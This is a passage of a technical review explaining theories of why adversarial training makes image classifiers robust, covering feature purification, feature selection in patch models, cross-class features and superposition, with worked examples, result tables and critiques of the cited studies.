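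Allen-Zhu and Li also prove a lower bound for simpler models. Linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and the network's neural tangent kernel can't withstand perturbations as large as the adversarially trained network can, whatever algorithm trains them. The neural tangent kernel is a linear model built on the gradients of a randomly initialised network, and it approximates how very wide networks learn when their weights barely move. Its failure suggests that a network of this kind can't become robust just by reweighting random features, and that its neurons have to learn the patterns. In a 2020 summary of the theory, Microsoft Research connected this result to a dispute about whether complexity makes networks fragile or is needed to make them robust. In Allen-Zhu and Li's setting both are true, because only the more complex network can become robust, but standard training leaves it fragile.

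### Measurements in deep networks

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification outside their theoretical model by training an AlexNet and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. They compared each neuron's weights at random initialisation, after standard training, and after adversarial training that started from the weights from standard training.

They report that, for most neurons, training leaves little of the random initial direction, while adversarial training changes the trained weights only slightly. The cosine between initial and trained weights is at most a small constant, such as 0.2, and the cosine between standard and adversarially trained weights is at least a large constant, such as 0.8. Most pairs of different neurons also have a low cosine. They give 0.2 and 0.8 as examples when stating the principle, not as measured averages.

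With a cosine of 0.8, 36% of the new weight vector's squared length would be orthogonal to the old one. In the example with 10,000 patterns, removing the whole mixture changes only about 7%. A neuron with a cosine of 0.8 could have lost a mixture, but it could also have replaced a substantial part of its feature.

The comparison is also harder to interpret in deeper layers, because a neuron there receives its inputs from other neurons, which adversarial training also changes. The neuron's weights could stay the same while it comes to respond to something else in the image.

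Further evidence comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's images of what neurons in a deep residual network respond to, which became cleaner after adversarial training. Adversarial perturbations for the standard network looked like dense noise, as an attack on a mixture of thousands of patterns should, while those for the robust network looked purer.

However, adversarial training could produce cleaner pictures without removing a dense mixture. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) derive sparse gradients for two-layer ReLU networks. For certain loss functions, they show that adversarial training is equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss plus penalties on large weights and on the network's gradient with respect to the image. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the gradient penalty favours gradients concentrated on few pixels. This argument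 doesn't require hidden patterns or a mixture. The two accounts should differ most under ℓ2 training, where purification should still remove the mixture but the gradient penalty doesn't favour gradients concentrated on few pixels.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Because the patterns are orthogonal and there are no more of them than dimensions, removing one pattern from a neuron doesn't disturb the others. If a network has to represent overlapping features, as in the superposition account, a neuron can't be pure in this sense, and some interference would remain even after the mixture was completely removed.

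Gradient descent trains the weights wᵢ, but the thresholds bᵢ rise on a schedule chosen for the proof. This matters because, in the example, the thresholds are the main reason a standard network fails at 0.14 rather than at 0.01, where a linear classifier fails. The theorems show that gradient descent learns and purifies the patterns when the thresholds are set for it, but not that it would find suitable thresholds itself.

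In both the theorems and the AlexNet and ResNet-34 comparison, adversarial training starts from a network already trained on unchanged images. Mądry and colleagues, and most later researchers, trained from random weights instead. Starting from a trained network makes the old features much more likely to survive, because small updates tend to keep a network near where it began. The claim that adversarial training learns no new features is therefore less well supported for networks that never had standard training.

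Natural images are also more complex than sparse sums of patterns. Microsoft Research acknowledged this and added that the dense mixtures in real networks might have other structure too. A theory of deep networks might have to include purification at several levels, from simple features to those built on them, which the two-layer proofs don't cover.

### Purified features in pre-training

Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, extended the idea to pre-training, the first stage of transfer learning. They report that adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 takes 20 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with one hour for standard training. If robustness carried over to later tasks, only the organisation that pre-trains the network would need to do adversarial training.

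They use nearly the same sparse coding model, but they study the best possible networks rather than the path that gradient descent takes. Many networks reach nearly the lowest possible clean loss. In some of them, each neuron responds to a single pattern, and in others it responds to several, up to some number m. An ℓ2 attack of length ε raises the loss by about ε√k if each neuron responds to one pattern, and by about ε√(mk) if each responds to m. One pattern in the image is enough to activate a neuron that responds to several, and the attacker can then exploit the other patterns too. Minimising the adversarial loss therefore leaves almost no neurons that respond to more than one pattern.

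This differs somewhat from the purification Allen-Zhu and Li describe. Their neurons have one strong pattern and tiny amounts of thousands of others, whereas the neurons of Xing and colleagues have a few patterns at about equal strength. Reducing such a neuron to one pattern would turn its weight vector considerably. With four equal patterns, the cosine between the weights before and after would be only 0.5. Both theories hold that mixed neurons are fragile, but they predict different degrees of similarity between the weights before and after adversarial training.

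Xing and colleagues found the same result for contrastive learning, except that only attacks on dissimilar pairs of images purify the neurons. The network scores a pair by multiplying the two images' features. If both images show the same object, an attack that makes an absent pattern appear in one has little effect, because the pattern is still absent from the other. In a dissimilar pair, the other image may contain that pattern, so the attack changes the score. In a simulation with 1,000 patterns and 10,000 neurons, the loss under attack grew for dissimilar pairs as the number of patterns per neuron rose, but hardly changed for similar ones.

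For their main experiment, they pre-trained ResNet-18 networks, replaced the last layer and trained only the new layer on CIFAR-10. These are the results under PGD, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Pre-training on CIFAR-10 | Training of the new last layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| Standard | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial, with labels | Standard | 84.7% | 42.9% |
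| Adversarial, with labels | Adversarial | 83.6% | 48.4% |
| Adversarial, contrastive | Standard | 83.1% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial, contrastive | Adversarial | 80.7% | 46.2% |

After adversarial training with labels, the network had 49.5% robust accuracy with its original last layer. Replacing that layer with a new one trained without adversarial examples preserved most of this robustness. Adversarially training only the last layer of a standard network did not make it robust and halved its clean accuracy. Robustness evidently depends on the earlier layers, as the theory requires.

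But any explanation in which adversarial training makes the network's representation more stable predicts the same results as those in the table. The evidence that the neurons themselves became purer consists of pictures of the first-layer filters. After adversarial training, each filter had fewer colours, and some concentrated on a small central area. Purer filters in one layer are consistent with both versions of the theory, and with the preference for sparse gradients that Lunk and colleagues describe.

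Training that purifies features in theory doesn't always make networks robust in practice. Xing and colleagues cite a proof by Wen and Li (2021) that random masking, a kind of data augmentation, also purifies features in contrastive learning. Masking takes much less computation than an attack, but when Xing and colleagues tried it without adversarial training, their networks didn't become effectively robust. Either masking purified real networks less than it purifies the theoretical model, or pure features aren't enough for robustness. They suggest that thresholds are part of the reason, because a stronger attack requires higher thresholds and masking doesn't train the network to raise them.

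### Does the network keep all its features?

If adversarial training only cleaned up existing features, it should barely reduce clean accuracy, but the drop is usually several percentage points. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (Zhou and Pei, 2025) uses dense mixtures to explain this drop. In the paper's model, each class has two features, such as a cat's ears and whiskers. Both features appear in 60% of a class's images, and each appears alone in 20%. Under standard training, a network that has learned to recognise ears still gains from learning whiskers, because some cats' ears aren't visible.

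Under adversarial training, a neuron that is just beginning to detect whiskers still responds to a mixture of features. If the network uses this neuron, an attacker can exploit it in all the images where ears were already enough for a correct classification. Zhou and Pei derive a condition under which this harm outweighs the benefit, so that training does not favor learning to detect whiskers at all. With the values in their example, learning to detect whiskers would raise the average robust error by about 0.15.

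They chose those values for illustration and didn't measure them in a network. They also take k to be the number of classes, although in the original theory it is the number of patterns in an image. Their argument uses the theory of dense mixtures without testing it. But the argument does show that a network could miss features even if the purification theory is correct, because a feature may be too dangerous to start learning before it is purified.

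*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) observed a loss of features directly in small networks that store many artificial features in few dimensions. When each feature was present in 10% to 22% of inputs, networks with ℓ2 adversarial training consistently represented fewer features than networks with standard training. The difference disappeared outside this range. When features were present more often, both kinds of network dropped most of them, and when features were present in 2% of inputs or fewer, both kept them all.

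These networks had fewer dimensions than features, so the result doesn't contradict the theorems of Allen-Zhu and Li, in which every pattern has its own direction. But it limits how far one can extend their claim that adversarial training removes no features. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) departs from that claim even in a two-layer network. It assumes the data contain separate robust and non-robust features, and proves that standard training learns mainly the non-robust features, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones.

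## Does adversarial training make a network choose different features?

When more than one set of features fits the training labels, the training algorithm determines which set the network uses. Researchers have proved that, for some simple kinds of data, gradient descent produces a fragile network even though a robust one would fit equally well. Adversarial training may therefore work by changing which features a network learns, rather than by purifying features it would have learned anyway.

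### Fragile networks on clustered data

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied data that form k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster's centre μⱼ has length √d, and the centres are nearly orthogonal. All points in cluster j have the label yⱼ, which is +1 or −1. A feature here is the direction of a cluster's centre.

A robust two-layer network for these data needs only one neuron per cluster:

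$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j \,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{4}{d}\,\mu_j \cdot x - 2\Big)$$

At the centre of a cluster, that cluster's neuron outputs 2 and the others output zero. If d is 10,000 and k is 25, and we ignore the spread of points within each cluster, an attacker needs an ℓ2 change of length 50, half the length of the input, to reduce the active neuron's output to zero.

A linear classifier with weights Σyⱼμⱼ/d also labels every centre correctly, with an output of +1 or −1. But it responds to all 25 directions, so an attacker can push along all of them at once and needs a change of length only 20, or √(d/k) in general.

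Frei and colleagues proved that an ordinary two-layer ReLU network ends up as fragile as the linear classifier, up to a constant factor, as long as neither label is rare. The network labels nearly all new points correctly, yet a change of order √(d/k) flips nearly all its answers. The proof is for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It holds for networks of any width, so the extra parameters that Bubeck and Sellke's law requires aren't enough to make a network robust.

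The successful perturbation is a multiple of Σyⱼμⱼ, which the attacker adds or subtracts depending on the label. The same perturbation works on nearly every input and on every network that training could converge to, which also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. An earlier paper, *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), had proved fragility only at the training points. Frei and colleagues also point out that if the clusters are tight, giving each new point the label of its nearest training point is far more robust than using the trained network. Robust solutions are therefore easy to find on these data, and the fragility comes from how the network learns.

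### Feature averaging

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that when a network is trained on nearly the same data from small random weights, each neuron's weights are close to the average of one class's cluster centres after a finite number of steps.

This mixing is much stronger than in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, where the dense mixtures are faint. An average of five clusters gives all five equal weight, and its cosine with any one centre is only 0.45.

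More detailed labels can prevent the averaging. If the training labels identify each point's cluster, gradient descent provably makes each neuron represent a single cluster, and the network withstands input changes of order √d. This robustness depends on gradient descent as well as the labels, because Li, Pan and colleagues also constructed a fragile network that identifies every cluster correctly but that gradient descent doesn't find.

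To test the idea on photographs, they divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 on the group labels and another on all ten class labels, then used both to tell the two groups apart. The network trained on ten labels was more accurate under ℓ2 attacks. They found the same result when the task was to separate odd from even MNIST digits.

However, standard CIFAR-10 networks already learn from ten labels and are still fragile. If averaging is the cause, it must also happen within a class, for example between a cat's ears and its whiskers. Li, Pan and colleagues conjecture that networks combine many small, meaningful features in this way. Their proof is far from covering that case because it assumes that the number of dimensions d is at least of order k¹⁰, or about ten billion for ten clusters, ignoring constants.

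Gradient descent's bias toward fragile solutions depends partly on the activation function. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) cite a proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow converges to robust networks on clustered data when the neurons use a polynomial version of ReLU.

Smorodinsky and colleagues studied how quickly a network of two neurons learns the most robust boundary between two points on a line. The points are at −1 and +1, so this boundary is at 0. Gradient descent approaches it, but for almost all starting weights the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/ln(t), where t is the number of training steps. If the boundary is off by 0.1 after a thousand steps, the error halves after about a million steps and halves again after about a trillion. The delay does little harm in this example, because after a thousand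 steps the network already withstands changes of up to 0.9, and the maximum possible is 1. The researchers think larger networks are highly unlikely to converge faster, but they haven't proved it.

### Images as patches

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, by Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li, studies data that offer a network two kinds of feature, whereas clustered data offer only one kind, which the network combines badly. The paper models an image as a set of patches. Each class has a robust feature u and a non-robust feature v, both directions in the space of possible patches. A few patches contain u with a high strength α, and the many others contain v with a low strength β. Every patch also contains random noise about as large as β. For a cat, u might be the ears and v a faint fur texture spread over the background.

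The network applies each of its filters to every patch and adds up the results. It can classify clean images almost perfectly using either the robust features alone or the non-robust features alone, so which kind it ends up using depends on which grows faster during training.

A filter's weights are approximately Au + Bv, where A and B start out small. For small inputs, the activation function is proportional to the cube of its input, so a patch with strength α contributes about (αA)³/3 to the output. The derivative of this with respect to A is α³A². Adding up the patches gives the growth rates

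$$\dot{A} \propto A^2 \sum \alpha^3, \qquad \dot{B} \propto B^2 \sum \beta^3$$

where the first sum covers the robust patches and the second the non-robust ones.

In the simulation, each image has one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums of the cubed strengths are therefore 2³ = 8 for the robust feature u and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust feature v, so v's coefficient B grows faster than u's coefficient A. The gap widens because a larger coefficient also grows faster. If A and B start equal, A has only about doubled by the time B rises sharply. The network then fits the labels using v, the gradient shrinks, and u remains almost unlearned.

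Li and Li prove that standard training ends this way whenever the non-robust sum is much larger than the robust sum. Clean accuracy approaches 100% and robust accuracy approaches zero. A successful attack replaces the true class's non-robust feature v with another class's v in every non-robust patch. Since this attack doesn't depend on the network's weights, it should transfer to other networks trained on the same kind of data.

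### The two phases of adversarial training

In the simulation, the attacker may change each value in a patch by up to ε = 1.2. This is enough to erase a non-robust feature of strength 1, but a robust feature of strength 2 still has 0.8 left. Cubing what remains gives the growth factors under the strongest attack:

| Feature | Patches | Strength | Growth factor, no attack | Strength left after the attack | Growth factor under attack |
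|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| Non-robust | 15 | 1 | 15 | none | 0 |

The attack slows the robust feature to about a sixteenth of its normal rate, but it stops the non-robust feature completely.

Adversarial training suppresses the non-robust feature only after the network has begun to rely on it. Li and Li's attack takes a single step proportional to the network's gradient, up to a maximum length. The gradient is tiny at first, so the attack does almost nothing and the non-robust feature grows as in standard training. As the network comes to rely on that feature, the gradient and the attack grow too, until the attack cancels the feature and the feature stops growing. The robust feature continues to grow and eventually overtakes it.

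In the simulation's first phase, the network reaches perfect clean accuracy using mainly non-robust features, but its robust accuracy stays at zero. The second phase begins around iteration 150 of 1,000, when the non-robust features nearly stop growing and the robust features and robust accuracy begin to rise. Li and Li prove that adversarial training ends with robust accuracy close to 100% against every attack within the budget.

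### Measurements on photographs and digits

Nobody can measure A and B directly in a deep network trained on photographs, so Li and Li used representation inversion to make two new sets of images. One set matched the originals' representations in a standard network, and the other matched their representations in an adversarially trained network. Li and Li treated the first set as containing non-robust features and the second as containing robust ones. During training, they tracked how accurately a network classified each set.

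The experiments used a ResNet-18 on MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and a larger WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with a budget of 8/255. On all three datasets, networks with standard training learned mainly non-robust features. Adversarial training suppressed these features and strengthened the robust ones.

This result agrees with the theory, but the test is partly circular. The "non-robust" images are matched to the internal activity of a standard network, so another standard network should classify them easily whatever they contain. Adversarially trained networks have an advantage on the other set for the same reason. The measurements show that the two kinds of training lead networks to rely on different evidence, but they support less strongly the claim that one kind of feature grows first and the other overtakes it.

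### How much the patch model assumes

The result for standard training depends largely on the assumptions about the data. If the simulation had a second robust patch of strength 2, the growth factor would be 16 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, so standard training would slightly favor the robust feature. The theorem excludes such close cases by assuming that the non-robust sum is much larger. Whether photographs meet this condition has to be tested, although the fragility of standard networks suggests that they meet a similar one.

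The proof also requires a budget large enough to erase every weak feature but much too small to erase a strong one. Real features presumably have a range of strengths, including some close to the budget. The general idea may still hold, because an attack can change which feature the network learns without erasing any. If the attacker always uses the full budget ε, the growth factors in the simulation become (2 − ε)³ for the robust feature and 15(1 − ε)³ for the non-robust one. The robust feature then grows faster once ε exceeds about 0.32, when the non-robust feature still has about two thirds of its strength.

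The first phase may depend on the kind of attack. Li and Li's attack is weak at first because the network's gradient is small. FGSM ignores the size of the gradient and uses the full budget from the start of training, so it might suppress the non-robust features immediately. Li and Li leave attacks with many steps, such as PGD, and networks with more than two layers to future work. Real networks trained with one-step attacks are often less robust than Li and Li's theorem, like Allen-Zhu and Li's, would predict.

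In the model, either kind of feature is enough for almost perfect accuracy, so the model can't explain why robust networks usually lose some clean accuracy. The features are also all orthogonal, so learning one never interferes with another.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, standard training on a dataset reduced to robust features gave 2.0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. If adversarial training worked only by choosing robust features, standard training on this dataset should have done nearly as well. Fragile features that the filter missed may account for part of the gap. The rest could come from weaknesses that don't correspond to any useful feature, like those Nakkiran exploited. The patch model leaves out such weaknesses.

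*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a stronger result in a simpler setting, a linear transformer that learns a classification task from labelled examples in its input. If gradient flow adjusts only the last layer, adversarial training under ℓ2 attacks approaches the best possible robust classifier from any starting weights. The loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Unlike in the patch model, the order in which features grow therefore doesn't affect the final result.

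### Selection or purification?

Allen-Zhu and Li say that adversarial training neither adds robust features nor removes non-robust ones, while Li and Li prove that it strengthens robust features and suppresses non-robust ones. Both results are theorems about two-layer networks, so the difference must come from their assumptions, mainly those about the data.

In the purification theory, every pattern contributes about equally to the label and is strong enough to survive the attack when present, so the network has no redundant patterns to drop and no better ones to switch to. Adversarial training can usefully change only the dense mixtures in the network's neurons, because only they are fragile. In the patch model, each class has two interchangeable features and the attack can erase one of them, so switching features is possible and useful.

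The disagreement is also partly about terminology, because the dense mixture that purification removes is a non-robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. In the patch model, the non-robust feature remains after adversarial training, but training stops it from growing while the robust feature overtakes it.

The theories differ on what a standard network has learned before adversarial training. According to the purification theory, it has already learned all the robust patterns in slightly impure form, whereas in the patch model it has hardly begun to learn them. Adversarially training a standard network should therefore barely change the direction of its neurons' weight vectors if the purification theory is right, and should add large new components to them if the patch model is right.

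Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison of weights favours purification, but their adversarial training started from standard weights, which made that result more likely. Li and Li's proof starts from random weights. The small networks in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* lost features, which is evidence against purification as a complete account. Photographs probably contain both patterns that a network needs and patterns that it can replace, so both processes could occur in the same network.

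### Features that several classes share

A network can also change which robust features it uses during adversarial training. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, distinguish features that belong to one class from cross-class features, which several classes share, as cars and trucks share wheels. They use this distinction to explain robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy on test images late in adversarial training.

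Class attribution similarity (CAS) measures how much a network uses shared features. The network's last layer computes each class score by multiplying each internal feature's value by its weight for that class and adding the products. Averaging these products over adversarial versions of the test images gives each class a list of contributions, one per feature. CAS is the sum of the positive cosines between the lists for every ordered pair of different classes. CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs, so its CAS can't exceed 90.

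These are their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different ℓ∞ budgets:

| Training budget | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best epoch | CAS, last epoch | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

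During adversarial training, CAS rises until robust accuracy peaks, then falls below its early value. Wei and colleagues found the same decline after the peak on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under an ℓ2 budget, and in a vision transformer. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, CAS barely differed between the best and last checkpoints.

Their explanation is that wheels raise the score for "truck" even when the image shows a car. Early in training this does little harm, because wheels also help rule out frogs and birds. Later, the network classifies most attacked training images correctly, and the remaining loss comes partly from the score it still gives to "truck". It can reduce this loss by relying less on wheels and more on details that only cars have, or by memorising individual images. Either change helps on the training images but leaves the network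 with less useful evidence for classifying new ones.

### Why training would discard useful evidence

Wei and colleagues analysed a model with three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. When a feature is present, its strength has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The network gives weight w₁ to each class's own feature and w₂ to the shared ones. For an image of class 1, the score for class 1 minus the score for class 2 is

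$$w_1 e + w_2 s_{13}$$

where e is the strength of class 1's own feature and s₁₃ is that of the feature it shares with class 3. The feature shared with class 2 cancels out. An ℓ∞ attack reduces the difference by 2ε(w₁ + w₂).

The training loss depends on whichever wrong class comes closest. The shared evidence that counts is therefore the smaller of s₁₂ and s₁₃, which averages μ − σ/√π. Using a class's own feature lowers the loss as long as ε is below μ/2, but using shared features lowers it only if

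$$\varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big)$$

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the two limits are 0.50 and 0.36. For budgets between them, adversarial training sets w₂ to zero. Yet Wei and colleagues prove that raising w₂ from zero up to w₁ always makes the network more likely to rank the correct class above any given wrong one under attack, because two independent pieces of evidence are less noisy than one.

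In the model, minimising a robust loss can discard features that help robust accuracy. But the model describes only the weights at the end of training, so it doesn't prove that a network first learns shared features and then stops using them. The result also depends on the loss, which is the negative of the worst-case margin and so decreases as the average margin grows, even when this doesn't produce more correct answers. Standard cross-entropy loss, by contrast, levels off once the margin is large.

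### Does losing shared features cause robust overfitting?

Wei and colleagues varied the labels as well as the budget, the norm and the architecture. An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 100%. In distillation, a second network, the teacher, supplies softer labels, which might give a picture of a car some probability of being a truck. Training then penalizes the network less for using features that cars and trucks share, such as wheels. With distillation, CAS was about the same at the best and last epochs, and robust overfitting was reduced. For the three-class model, Wei and colleagues also proved that softer labels raise the budget at which training drops shared features.

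In networks trained with one-step attacks, robust accuracy eventually collapsed to nearly zero and CAS fell to 2.1. CAS was much lower in networks with standard training than in robust ones, and it hardly changed late in standard training.

None of these experiments adds or removes shared features directly. Each changes something else about training, and CAS and robust accuracy change together. Memorising the training images could cause both declines, in which case the loss of shared features would be a symptom of robust overfitting. CAS also doesn't determine robustness. At a budget of 8/255, the network had a CAS of 16.7 at epoch 10 and 9.0 at the end of training, when its robust accuracy was higher. A stronger test would keep the last layer's use of shared features constant during late training and check whether robust accuracy still fell.

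The effect of softer labels also depends on the teacher, and even a highly robust teacher can fail to make its student more robust. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines such cases and uses a theory of feature learning on patches to explain how a teacher's labels can harm the features the student learns.

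## Does packing many features into few dimensions cause the vulnerability?

Features here are directions in activation space. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory and the patch model both put every feature at right angles to all the others, but a real layer may not have enough dimensions for that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. An attacker might exploit these overlaps.

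### Superposition and interference

Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features, with directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. To read back a feature, the network takes the inner product of the layer's activation with that feature's direction. Any two of the directions have an inner product of −0.5, so the readout for feature 1 is

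$$x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 - 0.5\,x_3$$

where the xᵢ are the true strengths of the features. The last two terms are interference. If only feature 2 is present, with strength 1, the readout for feature 1 is −0.5, and a ReLU turns this into the correct answer, zero. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the readout for feature 1 is 0.5 instead of 1. But if each feature appears independently in 5% of inputs, these two appear together in only one input in 400. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from most inputs.

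With more dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. If 10,000 directions are spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.03, positive or negative. If an input contains ten features, each with strength 1, their interference with another feature partly cancels and comes to about 0.1. A threshold of 0.3 therefore removes nearly all of it.

An attacker can instead make the overlaps add up. If the attacker changes each of the 10,000 features by 0.01, matching the sign of its overlap with the target, the target's readout shifts by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03, or 3. This is 30 times the natural interference and far above the threshold. The change has an ℓ2 length of 1, compared with 3.2 for the input.

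In general, if n directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions, an ℓ2 change of length ε can shift one feature's readout by up to

$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}$$

If each feature has its own dimension, an attacker can shift it by at most ε. If features share dimensions, the attacker can shift one further by adding up many tiny effects. The dense mixtures that Allen-Zhu and Li describe also allow this, but training can remove those mixtures without losing any features. A network can completely remove the interference between features that share dimensions only by dropping features or gaining dimensions.

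The attacker in this example changes features directly. Against a real network, an attacker can change only the pixels, and the earlier layers limit which combinations of features those changes can produce.

### The first toy models

Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples and tested it in small models. Each input is a list of features x, which the model compresses with a weight matrix W and tries to reconstruct as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Without superposition, the weights that reconstruct the first feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε now stands for a small overlap, and an attacker can use every non-zero entry.

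Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse inputs because the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time, which masks the gradient. Elhage and colleagues therefore calculated the best ℓ2 attack on each feature directly, limiting its size to 10% of the average input length, and used the most harmful one. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times its original level. This rise closely tracked the number of features per dimension, estimated as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. In a purely linear model this relation follows from the algebra above, so the experiment mainly shows that ReLUs and thresholds don't prevent the attack.

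More data wouldn't help in this setting, because the best model for unlimited sparse data still uses superposition. This differs from the explanation by Schmidt and colleagues, in which the fragility disappears once there are enough examples.

Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that superposition could explain why robust networks are less accurate and have features that are easier to interpret, since a network would have to give up some features to become robust. But they were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because other theories explain adversarial examples without it. In a brief experiment, they found that adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the input's length.

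### Interventions in both directions

Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 copies of a toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden units, varying how often each feature appeared, from every input to one input in ten. Sparser features led to more superposition, and models with more superposition were more vulnerable. For attacks calculated using Elhage and colleagues' method, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

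Varying the sparsity also changes the test inputs, so the arrangement of the features isn't the only difference between the 30 models. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the result against their hypothesis, because sparser inputs leave fewer active ReLUs for an attacker to use.

They then tested the other direction by training new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained models were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In the pair of models they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average without adversarial training.

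The number of features per dimension doesn't fully determine vulnerability. Adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Vulnerability also dipped at the sparsity where models arrange features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements are more robust than others with the same number of features.

Their second intervention, adversarial training, is weaker evidence about the cause of adversarial examples than their first. It lowered both vulnerability and superposition, but superposition could have fallen as a side effect of whatever made the models robust.

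### Why adversarial training drops features

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi proposed that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent and needs less superposition.

To test this, Elimadi used the same toy model but made 30 of the features strong and 70 weak. When present, a strong feature has a value of up to 6, and a weak one up to 0.2. Adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels. Models with standard training kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

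The exact match is weak evidence because the experiment's design nearly guarantees it. The attacker's budget was 10% of the average input length. Given how the data were generated, that is about 1.4 when each feature appears in 22% of inputs and about 0.9 when each appears in 10%. These budgets are roughly five to seven times the largest possible weak feature, and half the budget would erase every weak feature in a typical input. Even the smallest strong feature was more than three times the budget. No feature had an intermediate strength that would have made the outcome uncertain.

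Dropping the weak features also adds very little reconstruction error, because they make up only about 0.25% of the total squared signal. Once an attack can overwrite them, reconstructing them does more harm than good.

This argument does not require superposition. A model with 100 hidden units could give every feature its own dimension, but an attacker with the same budget could still overwrite the weak features. Adversarial training would probably drop them in this model too. Running the experiment with 100 hidden units would show whether interference contributes to the result.

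Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful interference than the others, but this claim is hard to assess. The paper defines the interference matrix as WWᵀ, where W has 20 rows and 100 columns. This gives a 20 by 20 matrix that compares hidden units with one another, whereas the overlaps between the 100 features are in WᵀW. Even if the formula is only a misprint, the claim is still hard to assess because Elimadi rescaled the features' directions to length 1 before measuring interference. A dropped feature's direction has a length below 0.01, so rescaling it mostly magnifies whatever training happened to leave behind.

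### Sparse autoencoders on a real network

Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. The coefficients of this sum are the SAE's latents, and researchers often treat each latent as a feature.

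Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ImageNet networks that Salman and colleagues had trained against ℓ2 attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active latents, SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, because activations are harder to reconstruct when a layer contains more features. They said they had no other hypothesis for the lower error.

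Another possible explanation is that the activations of robust networks vary in fewer directions. Suppose a layer's activations varied in only ten directions. An SAE with 16 active latents could reconstruct them with zero error, even if superposition were severe, with a hundred features packed into those directions.

It's also unclear which network they studied. They call it a ResNet18 but give the widths of its four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. The stages of a ResNet-18 have widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512. Stevinson and colleagues likewise give 512 for the final representation of a ResNet-18 and 2,048 for that of a ResNet-50. Either the name of the network or the description of its layers must be wrong. The error doesn't affect comparisons between robust and standard versions of the same network, but it affects any estimate of the number of features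 per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis also counted the active latents for clean and attacked images, averaging over 100,000 images for each figure:

| Layer | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Layer 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Layer 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Layer 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Layer 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

If attacks work by slightly activating many overlapping features, attacked images should have more active latents. The PGD results fit this prediction well, especially at layer 4, where the count almost triples. FGSM raises the count there by less than 2%, yet it also fools most standard networks much of the time. A successful attack therefore may not require a large increase in active latents.

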